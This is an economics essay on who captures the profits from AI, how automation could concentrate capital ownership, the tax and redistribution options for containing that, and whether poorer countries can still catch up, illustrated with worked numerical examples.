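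Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat to the leading developers than they appear, because those developers' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This is a good reason to expect the developers to keep their customers, but a weaker reason to expect large profits, since a developer that has to lower its prices to what a free model costs to run cannot earn much on that part of its business.

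Open models account for much of the use of AI but little of the revenue. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many different models. Yet Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so its figures probably exaggerate how widely people use open models. They also make the market for models look more competitive than it is. The concentration index for these eight firms, measured by revenue, would be at least 4,100, about the same as for memory. Adding Google and other American developers would lower it.

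This fits Catalini's expectation that open models will take most of the volume while closed models keep the top of the market. If so, developers' profits depend on how many customers need the best model. If most work needs only last year's model, a growing share of AI use will earn developers almost nothing.

Application firms might gain if models become commodities, as Evans expects. But Catalini warns that developers can use the data these firms' customers generate as they work to train a model that offers the same service. Firms that route each request to the cheapest suitable model are in an even weaker position, because their service is easy to copy and a developer can undercut it with a cheap model of its own.

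### Where the money has gone so far

AI developers take in a lot of revenue per employee. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the figure at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any technology company in a ranking of the world's 2,000 largest listed firms. But developers pay much of their revenue to suppliers. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its optimistic projections for 2025, which Epoch AI takes from press reports, showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion.

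Companies further up the supply chain receive most of what data-centre owners spend. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60% of its total cost. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, still too little to meet demand. Evans put the figure at just over $200 billion for the four largest in 2024. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five big technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow within months. The technology companies may eventually earn this money back, but their suppliers have already received it.

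Scarcity has also moved within the chip industry. Between early 2024 and May 2026, memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory these chips need. A memory shortage could explain the increase, but so could chip designers putting more memory on each chip.

Customers can respond to high memory prices by using less of it. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. If memory gets too expensive, more customers will accept the efficient models, which limits what the three memory makers can charge.

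Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, faces growing competition from the chips Google develops with Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. But competing chips also need fast memory and advanced packaging. If Google and others break Nvidia's hold on the market, some of Nvidia's profit could go to the memory makers and TSMC before any of it reaches users.

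Suppliers can have high revenue without high profits, and high profits during a shortage may not last. A better test of lasting market power is whether they can still charge far more than their costs after having several years to build new factories.

### What an index fund would catch

Many small investors own shares through an index fund, which holds every company in a share index, usually in proportion to its market value. The fund shares in AI's profits only if companies in the index keep them. If an index is worth 100 and AI creates a gain worth 20 to the companies that keep it, the gain would lift the index to 120 only if companies in the index kept all of it.

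| What happens to the gain | Index afterwards |
|---|---|
| A few chip makers in the index keep it | 120 |
| Hundreds of companies in the index use AI and keep it | 120 |
| An unlisted developer or a foreign memory maker keeps it | 100 |
| Competition passes it on to customers | 100, with cheaper goods |
| An unlisted developer keeps it and also takes profits worth 10 from companies in the index | 90 |

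The fund does equally well in the first two cases, because it owns more of a company as that company grows. It misses out when the gains go to companies outside the index. Patel points out that an investor who owns the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has no stake in SK Hynix, and had none in Anthropic, which was private when they spoke. If AI turns out like electricity, Imas expects every successful company to use it, so buying the index would be enough. If a few firms capture the gains instead, Imas thinks it would be really hard for ordinary investors to buy a share of them.

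Even in the electricity case, competition may pass much of the gain on to customers as lower prices. Someone who owns a fund benefits from lower prices as a shopper, but cheaper goods do not pay for a retirement that depends on the fund rising in value.

A concentrated index also makes the fund riskier. Patel notes that a few big technology companies make up much more of the S&P 500 than they used to, and Caballero notes that market value has concentrated in AI-related firms. Suppose investors have already raised the index in the table to 120 because they expect the chip makers to keep the whole gain. If competition then forces the chip makers to pass that gain on to customers, the fund loses a sixth of its value even though the economy still gets the full gain from AI.

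Patel therefore hopes that AI models become a commodity as quickly as possible. Trammell sees a danger in that, because developers in a close race have less room to slow down and make their systems safe. Trammell argues that one developer could have a long lead without making only a few people rich, provided it is a listed company with many shareholders.

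## How ownership could concentrate, and what taxes could do

A listed AI company could have millions of shareholders and still make only a few people rich, because most people own very few shares. According to Trammell and Patel, out of every $100 of public shares held by American households in 2023, the richest 1% owned $54, the next 9% owned $39, the next 40% owned $6, and the poorer half owned $1. An average household in the top 1% therefore held about 2,700 times as much as an average household in the poorer half.

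Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

Incomes are more equal than wealth because most income is wages. If capital's share of income rose to 100% and all wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would be even greater if AI mainly raised the income of companies, since the poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in housing. The shift of income to capital would have these effects even before some fortunes grew faster than others.

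### How differences in saving compound

Suppose two families start equally rich and live entirely on income from capital. One saves 90% of that income and the other saves 50%. If the return on capital is r, the first family's fortune after t years, divided by the second's, is

ratio = ((1 + 0.9 × r) / (1 + 0.5 × r))^t

| Return on capital | Growth of the two fortunes per year | Time for the ratio to double |
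|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% and 0.5% | 175 years |
| 5% | 4.5% and 2.5% | 36 years |
| 20% | 18% and 10% | 10 years |

After 50 years at 5%, the first family has 2.6 times as much as the second. At 20%, it has more than 30 times as much, although the second family is also over a hundred times richer than when it started.

How concentrated ownership becomes therefore depends on both the return on capital and capital's share of income. In the hypothetical economy built on Caballero's model, owners eventually receive 83% of output, but their return falls to 1%, so a gap like this one would widen very slowly. Trammell and Patel expect the return to stay high, because the supply of workers would no longer limit how much machines could produce.

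Trammell and Patel think it hardly matters why the rich save more, since families that keep saving more will end up among the richest. But at a return of 5%, a family has to stay thrifty for generations to pull far ahead, which heirs often fail to do, while at 20% one thrifty person can do it in a lifetime.

### Investments closed to small savers

Fortunes also diverge if large investors earn higher returns. The young firms that produce much of each year's growth are usually private, so only founders, early employees and large investors own them. American private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

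Trammell and Patel attribute the increase mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. A secret algorithm is harder to value than a factory, and publishing its details could destroy its value. Large investors can pay experts to examine it, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares and the firm has less reason to go public. Extreme inequality would weaken that reason further, because the public would have little to invest.

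Small savers have some indirect access, since Microsoft's shareholders, for example, own part of OpenAI. In the June 2026 conversation with Patel, Trammell was less worried about the problem than in the essay. Leaving out the tiniest companies, private firms make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies. Trammell thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list their shares before long. AI could also do much of the disclosure work that discourages companies from listing. Trammell's best guess was that investing in the whole market would keep getting easier, despite the recent trend towards private ownership.

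Even if private firms held only a small share of corporate capital, they could widen wealth gaps by earning much more than listed firms. Suppose their share remains 19% and they return 30% a year, while listed firms return 10%. An investor who owns both in proportion earns 13.8% a year, and after 20 years has about twice as much as someone who could buy only listed shares. That gap might not last, because it would give listed companies and funds a strong reason to buy into private firms. The difference in returns is therefore more useful to track than the number of private firms.

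### Founders, heirs and gamblers

As long as investors need founders, new entrepreneurs keep families who are already rich from ending up with all the wealth. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which people can own and leave to their children.

Wages do something similar for each new generation. Young people save part of their pay, and by retirement they own much of the country's capital. If wages became a negligible part of income, a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Talent and education would matter far less. If people also lived longer, their children could be old before they inherited, unless the parents gave them money much earlier.

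Large families divide a fortune among more heirs, but if the return is high enough, each heir can still get more than the parents began with. If a family saves 90% of a 5% return, its fortune grows 3.7-fold in 30 years, and four children who share it equally each get slightly less than their parents began with. With a 20% return and the same saving rate, the fortune grows about 143-fold, and each child gets about 36 times what the parents began with.

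The main threat to such a fortune would be an heir who spends it, and without wages neither the heir nor their children could rebuild it. Families already use trusts to stop descendants from spending too quickly, and AI trustees might follow instructions more strictly than human trustees do. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20% and spent 5% would double every five years.

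Willingness to take risks also matters. For example, a yearly venture might have a 60% chance of doubling the money put into it and a 40% chance of losing it all. An investor who puts in everything each year has the highest average result, but only a 0.6% chance of avoiding ruin for ten years. One who always puts in half of their wealth typically gets about 3% poorer each year. One who always puts in a fifth typically gets about 2% richer each year, and no other fraction does better over the long run.

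That fifth follows from the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. A cautious person may still reasonably prefer less wealth and less risk. The rule also does little to help people who start poor catch up, because the rich can follow it too. A poor investor would have to take much bigger risks to catch up, and would probably lose the money.

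### Automation and the return on wealth

Trammell and Patel base their argument on differences between people. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) show how automation could concentrate wealth even if everyone were equally patient and earned the same return. Automation makes firms want more capital. In the model, people supply more of it only if the return rises, and a higher return makes each person's wealth grow faster.

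The model has an unusual rule, which is that nobody inherits. People start adult life with no savings, accumulate until they die, and use up what is left just before death. The return then settles above people's discount rate (the return at which they would neither build up wealth nor run it down) by

extra return = yearly death rate × γ × net capital share

As before, γ measures how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer. The net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation. Among people who earn the same wage, the richest 1% receive a fraction of total income equal to 0.01^(1 − net capital share). The table assumes a death rate of 2% a year and a γ of 2.

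| Net capital share | Extra return | Income share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 point | 3% |
| 50% | 2 points | 10% |
| 75% | 3 points | 32% |
| 90% | 3.6 points | 63% |

In this simple version, the rich are the people who have lived longest, so the model leaves out the dynasties that worry Trammell and Patel. It shows that abolishing inheritance would not by itself prevent great inequality if capital's share became very high. But the last two rows go far beyond the changes Moll and colleagues studied.

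They used the model to examine the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In the model, this automation accounted for about 60% of the changes in relative wages, lowered real wages in the bottom and middle of the distribution, and concentrated capital income at the top. They assumed that routine automation caused the whole fall in labour's share, although market power and housing may also have contributed.

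The result depends most on how savers respond. If families behaved as though they lived forever and cared about their descendants as much as themselves, they would supply any amount of capital at a fixed return. Automation would then lead to much more investment, average wages would rise in the long run, and the return on wealth would go back to its original level. Moll and colleagues consider that assumption extreme, but much of the disagreement about capital taxes depends on it.

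### A simulated wealth tax

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households as machines go from doing half of all tasks to about 95%. In the model, some households persistently earn higher returns than others, as studies of actual investors have found. Without a government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63, lower than the American figure today, and the richest 1% own 24% of the wealth.

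| Policy | Gini coefficient for wealth |
|---|---|
| No government | 0.63 |
| Income tax that pays for a basic income | 0.58 |
| Wealth tax of 1% a year | 0.19 |
| Wealth tax of 2% a year | 0.15 |
| Wealth tax of 5% a year | 0.17 |

In the simulation, a small wealth tax produces nearly all of the reduction in inequality between households, and higher rates add nothing. Part of the reason is that the state collects some of the tax in shares and gradually becomes the majority owner of the country's capital. Households are more equal largely because they own less of it. The simulation runs for 600 periods with yearly rates, so these figures describe an economy after roughly 600 years.

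Tax avoidance matters little in Wossnig's model, which lets owners understate their wealth and move it abroad at rates taken from research on real wealth taxes. With a 5% tax, about 7.6% of household wealth ends up offshore, but counting it hardly changes the Gini coefficient. Differences in returns matter far more. If the spread of returns (the standard deviation) is three percentage points instead of five, the richest 1% own 12% of untaxed wealth, and if it is seven they own 39%.

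The state takes the shares at book value and never has to sell them in a falling market, so Wossnig treats the effect of the wealth tax as an upper limit. The table shows a poor result for the basic income, but it measures only wealth, and a household that spends its payment each month may live much better without owning more. This model also treats capital and labour as complements, with an elasticity of 0.6, so it doesn't test the full automation that Trammell and Patel consider.

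In another version, foreigners own the AI models and charge the country a licence fee of about an eighth of its output. They gradually buy around 70% of the country's capital stock. A wealth tax on residents cannot reach these foreign owners, but a levy on AI revenue can if it is charged where customers use the service.

### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a high, progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain inequality under full automation. They think voters might accept it more easily than today's taxes, because people would no longer need the prospect of high earnings to motivate them to work, and because inherited wealth seems less deserved than pay.

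Albrecht objects that before full automation arrives, workers would bear much of the tax. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they stop investing until the return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax. Each worker then has less equipment, and wages fall. A worldwide agreement can stop owners from moving their capital to a country with lower taxes, but they can still spend their money instead of saving it.

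In this example, an economy has an income of $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. The government taxes income from capital at 20% and gives the revenue to workers. The table uses the constant-elasticity production function and ignores depreciation.

| | No response from savers | Full response, σ = 0.5 | Full response, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in capital | None | Down 18% | Down 50% |
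| Wages | $60.0 | $50.9 | $52.9 |
| Tax revenue | $8.0 | $8.2 | $5.0 |
| Wages plus revenue | $68.0 | $59.2 | $57.9 |
| Owners' income after tax | $32.0 | $33.0 | $19.9 |

If savers respond fully, workers end up slightly worse off than without the tax, even though they receive all the revenue. Albrecht adds that workers lose more when machines can replace them easily. That is true of their total income here, because the shrunken capital stock yields less tax revenue, but wages themselves fall a little less when σ is 2.

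The tax still makes incomes more equal, because owners lose a larger fraction of their income than workers do. The argument is therefore stronger against using the tax to raise workers' living standards than against using it to limit the concentration of wealth. The capital stock also takes time to shrink, so workers could gain for some years before they lost. And if people supply capital as they do in the model of Moll and colleagues, savers bear part of the loss and workers may remain better off.

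Under full automation, the tax does harm in a different way, by slowing growth. In the earlier example, $100 of machinery produces $30 a year and loses $5 to wear. Owners spend $15 of the remaining $25 and invest $10, so output grows by 10% a year. A 40% tax on the $25 takes $10, leaving owners with $15. If they still invest two fifths of what they have left, they invest $6, and growth falls to 6%. After 30 years, the economy is only a third as large as it would have been without the tax.

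When growth comes from accumulating capital, a lower saving rate slows it permanently, unlike in today's economy, because each dollar not saved also means losing everything that dollar would have built. This matters even to people who live on the tax revenue. A 10% tax would at first give them a quarter as much as a 40% tax, but growth would be 9%, and after about 50 years they would be getting more than under the 40% tax.

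### Taxes that discourage saving less

A flat tax on consumption avoids that loss because it takes the same fraction of spending now as later, so nobody has a reason to spend sooner. In the economy just described, a 100% tax on purchases, with the revenue shared equally among everyone else, would leave owners with half of the $15 of consumer goods and let others buy the rest. Owners would still invest $10, and growth would stay at 10%. Trammell and Patel, who added this point after publishing their essay, note that such a tax still lets ownership of capital concentrate, which matters to anyone who worries about the power that comes with it.

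Rich people also pay the tax only when they spend. An owner who consumes almost nothing and wants to build factories across the solar system would pay very little. A progressive consumption tax raises more from big spenders, but they might delay spending until a government lowers the rate.

Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on wealth do. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have used if they had lived longer. They propose taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. Such a tax would take longer to collect anything if people lived longer, and would collect nothing from owners who never died.

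Taxing land discourages nothing, since landlords can't make less land or move it abroad. But the tax can't raise more than the land earns. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, so taxing away all of those earnings and sharing them equally would give each person only about 5% of the average income. Including city land would raise that figure for as long as the land stayed valuable.

A government could also require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law does for foundations, and confiscate any shortfall. That would stop the wealth of the most determined savers from growing faster than everyone else's, but it would slow economic growth as much as a heavy tax on saving would.

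### Taxing AI itself

Politicians have proposed simpler taxes, such as a charge on each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, think a token tax could reduce inequality for a while but would eventually raise almost nothing. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that its share of income falls towards zero, while computers and robots stay relatively scarce. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of these physical machines, so governments would have to tax the machines instead.

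Wossnig assumes the reverse, that competition drives down the return on machines while the owner of a leading AI model keeps charging far more than the model costs to run. So the choice of tax depends on who keeps the profits from AI. A tax on all income from capital would be safer than a tax on only one part of the supply chain, but it would be harder to define and collect than a charge on tokens.

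Growiec and colleagues assume that inequality within each kind of property stays constant unless policy changes it, so their comparison leaves out the compounding that Trammell and Patel fear. They also leave people's saving decisions unspecified, so they can rank policies by how much each equalises incomes, but not by how much each reduces growth.

### Cash, public funds or shares for everyone

How a government raises money is a separate choice from how it hands the money out. Trammell points out in the conversation with Patel that a government could tax consumption and use the revenue to buy shares for everybody. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital.

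A universal basic income gives everyone cash and leaves the capital with its owners. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and either passes the dividends on to residents, as Alaska does, or spends them on public services, as Norway does. Universal basic capital gives people shares of their own. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme case in which people can also switch off some of the machines they own, much as workers today can strike.

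Suppose a government wants to pay out 10% of national income. With cash transfers, it has to raise that much in taxes every year. If capital earns 40% of national income, a fund that paid out all its income would need to own a quarter of the country's capital. But in the economy where owners reinvest $10 of every $25 they earn, the fund's share would shrink if it reinvested nothing. To keep its share, it could pay out only three fifths of its income, so it would have to start two thirds larger.

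| | Cash payments | Public fund | Shares for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Taxes every year | Buying or taking the capital | Buying or taking the capital |
| When people benefit | Almost at once | After the fund has grown | After people have received enough shares |
| What a hostile government must do to end it | Stop paying | Redirect the dividends | Seize or dilute private property |

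Cash transfers can help people sooner than shares can. Imas notes that universal basic capital would not produce returns soon enough to help people who lost their jobs within six months. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and tapers off as people earn more, guarantees everyone a minimum income from the day it becomes law. But shares are cheaper to buy before investors have priced in the profits from AI. Growiec and colleagues cite an argument by Korinek and Lockwood that shares in AI companies also work as insurance, since they pay most in the futures where workers lose the most income to AI. The insurance fails if the government picks the wrong companies, so a fund that holds the whole market would be safer than one that holds only today's AI developers.

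Cash payments can also fall behind average income without anyone cancelling them. If a basic income stays fixed while the economy grows by 10% a year, it loses nine tenths of its value relative to average income in about 24 years. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to tie the payment to income from capital, but they expect capital owners to lobby against that.

Imas worries most that a basic income would leave people with no other income dependent on whoever won the last election. Trammell and Ho reply that this may be too gloomy, because rich countries already support many people whose labour is not worth much, above all the elderly. The comparison with pensioners is only partly reassuring, because today's workers pay for pensions knowing that they will grow old themselves, whereas the owners of an automated economy would have no reason to expect ever to need a basic income.

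Shares offer better protection, because shareholders can vote and they keep their claim if the company moves abroad. But shares also depend on courts, and people can sell them. Growiec and colleagues think people must be unable to transfer their shares, or the rich would end up owning them again. Trammell and Ho see a case for letting people choose whether to spend a basic income or, if they fear that the payments might stop, use it to buy shares. But they also note that people might save too little, that a few owners of self-replicating drones could endanger everyone else, and that one large fund would cost less to manage than millions of small accounts.

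Imas expects governments to combine several schemes. A government could start with a negative income tax and use part of its revenue each year to buy shares. If it bought 1% of the nation's capital a year, it would own a quarter after 25 years, provided it also reinvested enough to maintain the share it already held. That would be a comfortable pace if automation took half a century, but far too slow if most wages disappeared within ten years.

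## Whether poorer countries can still catch up

A government can tax its rich residents to support people whose wages fall, but it has little power to tax owners who live abroad. That makes AI a harder problem for countries that own little of the world's capital. Such countries have mostly relied on their plentiful labour. For about 75 years the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest, and Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove the main reason for this.

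### Why poor countries have grown faster

Rich countries need new technology to keep growing, but a poor country can grow by importing equipment and methods that already exist. Its workers have had very little to work with, so each new machine adds a lot to output. Economists call this catch-up growth.

Suppose two countries have the same technology and population, but the rich one has $100,000 of capital per person and the poor one $10,000. In both, capital earns 40% of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one. The rich country produces $25,000 per person a year and the poor one about $10,000. Each invests a fifth of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out every year. In the rich country, the $5,000 of investment per person only replaces what wears out. The poor country invests $2,000 per person and loses $500 to wear, so its capital grows by 15% in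 the first year and its output by about 6%.

Now suppose machines do all the work. As in the earlier example, $100 of machinery produces $30 of output a year and loses $5 to wear, and the owners reinvest $10 beyond replacing what wears out. The capital stock then grows by 10% a year in both countries, because having idle workers nearby no longer raises a machine's output in the poor country.

| Capital per person | Rich country | Poor country | Gap |
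|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100,000 | $10,000 | Tenfold |
| After 30 years, if machines need workers | $100,000 | $55,000 | Less than twofold |
| After 30 years, under full automation | $1.7 million | $174,000 | Tenfold |

The poor country is much better off in the last row than in the row above it, but the income gap between the two countries has widened. The gap was only 2.5-fold at the start, because both countries had the same amount of labour, and it approaches tenfold once nearly all income comes from capital.

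The poor country could still catch up by saving more. If it reinvested $15 instead of $10 a year for every $100 of machinery, it would close the gap in about 52 years, but its people would have a third less to spend out of the same output. Foreign investment would help less than it used to. Foreign-owned factories have sent their profits abroad, but they have also paid local wages and trained local people. A factory without workers would leave the host country with only taxes and rent.

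### How AI abroad could make a country poorer

That example leaves out trade, through which AI could hurt a country that never adopts it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) base their argument on the terms of trade, the amount of imports that a country's exports will buy. A country that sells shirts and buys food gets poorer if machines elsewhere make shirts cheaper while the price of food stays the same.

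In their model, a poor country exports goods made by labour alone, and richer countries combine them with capital:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Machines that take over unskilled workers' tasks raise the share of income that goes to capital, which here includes people's skills. Firms adopt these machines only if they increase output, so the world as a whole gains. But unskilled workers receive a smaller share of the larger total. If their share drops from 60% to 50%, output has to rise by 20% for them to break even.

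Suppose the world has two countries with 50 workers each, and 300 units of capital, all in the rich country. AI then raises α from 0.4 to 0.5.

| | Before AI | With AI, same capital | With AI, after more investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 155 | 173 | 242 |
| Rich country's income | 109 | 130 | 181 |
| Poor country's income | 47 | 43 | 60 |

World output at first rises by only 12%, so the poor country loses 7% of its income. Its government cannot offset the loss through redistribution, because the winners live elsewhere and no institution can make them compensate the losers. A country with some capital of its own would receive part of the gain. In this example, it would come out ahead if it had more than about a quarter of the world's average capital per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to end up among the winners.

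In the last column, AI has made capital more profitable, and owners have invested until the return fell back to where it started. The capital stock has nearly doubled and wages are 30% higher than before AI, but the rich country's income is still three times the poor country's, up from 2.3 times. Wages are certain to recover only if capital and labour are the only inputs. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if production also needs resources in fixed supply, such as land or ores, the owners of those resources may take the gains and leave workers permanently worse off.

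The model assumes the bias against labour, but the paper also offers a reason for it. Limits on migration keep wages in rich countries high, so it is profitable there to invent machines that replace unskilled workers. Nobody would have designed such a machine for a country where labour is cheap, but once it exists, firms can use it anywhere at little extra cost.

Korinek and Stiglitz worry most that poorer countries will lose a route to catching up that has worked before. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to stick to growing rice. It built factories instead, began by exporting simple goods that needed many low-wage workers, and moved on to more complex ones. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that growth led only by such exports will no longer be possible, so convergence between rich and poor countries could be "arrested, perhaps even reversed". The model supports the direction of that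 forecast but cannot predict how soon machines will sew shirts more cheaply than people in the poorest countries.

### Cheap expertise

Korinek and Stiglitz also feared that AI know-how would stay inside a few private companies, whereas earlier technologies had drawn more on public research. Open-weight models have since greatly weakened that worry. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that regional models, such as SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, sometimes do better in local languages than the largest global models. InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI trained from scratch, covers five African languages.

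The case for optimism is that AI can supply the expertise poor countries lack. Training enough doctors, teachers and engineers takes generations. If a nurse with an AI system can do a specialist's screening, the nurse's labour becomes more valuable, unlike the shirt makers'. Poor countries also have fewer office jobs to lose. The World Bank's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), gives the share of jobs at risk of automation by generative AI as 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. AI could make people more productive in a further 16.2% and 18.7% of jobs respectively. These figures are based on how text and image systems could affect today's tasks, so capable robots would change them most in low- and middle-income countries, where the risk now looks lowest.

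The World Bank collects results from tools already in use.

| Place | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Maths tutor by text message, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months | Nearly a year's worth of learning, for about $5 a pupil |
| Kenya | Chatbot for mothers, in a randomised trial at 40 health facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often |
| Bangladesh | AI imaging for eye disease in diabetics | Nearly 40% more patients screened per day |
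| Telangana, India | AI weather forecasts for small farmers | Some raised farm spending by up to a third, others saved up to $560 |
| Kenya | AI business adviser on WhatsApp | Better results for firms already doing well, none for less profitable ones |

The Ghanaian result is striking for the price, but it will raise incomes only when the pupils start work. Today's ten-year-olds will do so in the mid-2030s, when the value of their schooling will depend on what human work still earns. The $560 is the top of a range. More screenings help only if patients then get treatment, and according to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Kenyan business adviser shows that cheap advice can widen gaps, since the owners who gained were better at choosing which suggestions to follow.

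AI tools from rich countries also work less well in poorer ones. A medical AI system in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from places where tests are routine. An eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images.

In the conversation with Patel, Imas draws hope from mobile banking, which is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany. Nigerians who had never had a bank branch could go straight to banking by phone. AI could make advice available in the same way, but it could less easily provide the things that advice depends on, such as the antibiotic for an infection it has identified. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access. In the same region, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and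 understand a simple text, so they could not use a tutor that works by text message.

### Estimates of the gap

New technology now reaches poor countries much sooner. Steam engines took about 80 years to spread to them, electricity 40 and computers 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones.

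Economists at the International Monetary Fund also expect uneven gains. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and they doubt that better preparation and access would fully close the gap. The World Bank likewise expects productivity gains to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones, but it attributes about two thirds of the difference to wider adoption of AI in advanced economies. If that is right, governments can do a lot to narrow the gap. The World Bank attributes the rest to the kinds of work people do. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) also points to the small role of knowledge-intensive services in poorer economies.

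In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the yearly growth that economies can sustain from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, so they would keep catching up, but much more slowly. The ratio between a rich economy's output and a poor one's would take about 56 years to halve, compared with about 25 at the old rates.

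Averages also don't show who gains within a country. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses records of how people in different countries use Anthropic's AI systems, and finds that in developing economies nearly all the value came from a small group of professionals. These records may understate how far the benefits reach, because they would not include, for example, a farmer who gets a forecast by text message through another company's system.

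Poor countries might also bear costs before they see gains. In the model in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI first, which makes capital more expensive for everyone. Emerging economies then pay more to borrow while they wait for their own productivity to rise. The divergence between the two groups is temporary in the model, but it can last a long time.

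### Buying shares in the world's companies

If income shifts from labour to capital, a country with plenty of labour can protect itself by owning more capital, at home or abroad. Trammell told Patel that countries outside the AI supply chain should start doing this soon, either through a national fund that invests abroad or by subsidising citizens who buy shares. Patel prefers this to retraining, since a country that is poor partly because of bad schools is unlikely to become the world's best at teaching people to use AI. Trammell would put shares first but also retrain people, in case powerful AI takes longer than expected.

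Bangladesh, for example, has about 175 million people and had a GDP of $458 billion in 2025. A fund worth 10% of GDP would start with $45.8 billion. The table leaves out inflation.

| | 5% return | 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the first year | $2.3 billion (0.5% of GDP) | $9.2 billion (2% of GDP) |
| Per person | $13 | $52 |
| Size after 20 years if it pays out nothing | $122 billion | $1.76 trillion |
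| Yearly income after that | $6 billion (1.3% of today's GDP) | $351 billion (77% of today's GDP) |

The fund is a modest help at a 5% annual return, but at 20% it could eventually support the country if the government withdraws nothing for two decades. To replace lost wages worth 30% of GDP immediately, the fund would have to be worth six times GDP at a 5% return, or one and a half times GDP at 20%.

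Trammell thinks widespread automation would usually come with high returns and rapidly falling prices for machine-made goods, so even small savings would buy a lot. The dangerous case is AI that is just good enough to undercut workers but not productive enough to earn high returns on capital. In that case, the fund would earn about 5% while export income fell. Trammell thinks a wider range of outcomes would be dangerous for poor countries because they start with so little.

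The fund's cost is a serious objection. Saving $45.8 billion over ten years would take 1% of GDP a year from a government that has clinics and power lines to build. One percent of the fund would pay for the Ghanaian maths tutor for 90 million pupils. While labour is underused, good projects at home may well earn more than foreign shares. Borrowing the money is riskier than saving it. If the government pays 9% interest and the shares return 5%, it loses $1.8 billion a year.

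Foreign governments could also seize or freeze the shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. A country at peace with the countries where it invests faces a smaller risk of that, but those countries might tax dividends to foreigners more heavily once dividends became the main source of income. Spreading the fund over many countries helps only partly, because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. The fund could also lose money to fraud at home, as Malaysia's state fund 1MDB did when billions of dollars were stolen from it. Giving citizens their own shares would make that kind of theft harder, though poor families might have to sell theirs early.

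The fund could also pick the wrong companies, so it should hold shares across the world and across industries. Unlike small savers, a national fund can buy into private companies. Trammell and Patel remark that an American could not get a direct stake in the AI developer xAI through a retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could. Even a broad fund will earn much less than 20% if share prices already include the expected profits.

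Imas thinks a broad fund would be enough to share in AI's gains if they spread widely, as electricity's did, but that sharing in them would be very hard if a few companies kept them. If the gains did spread, countries such as Nigeria would also have access to AI through open models.

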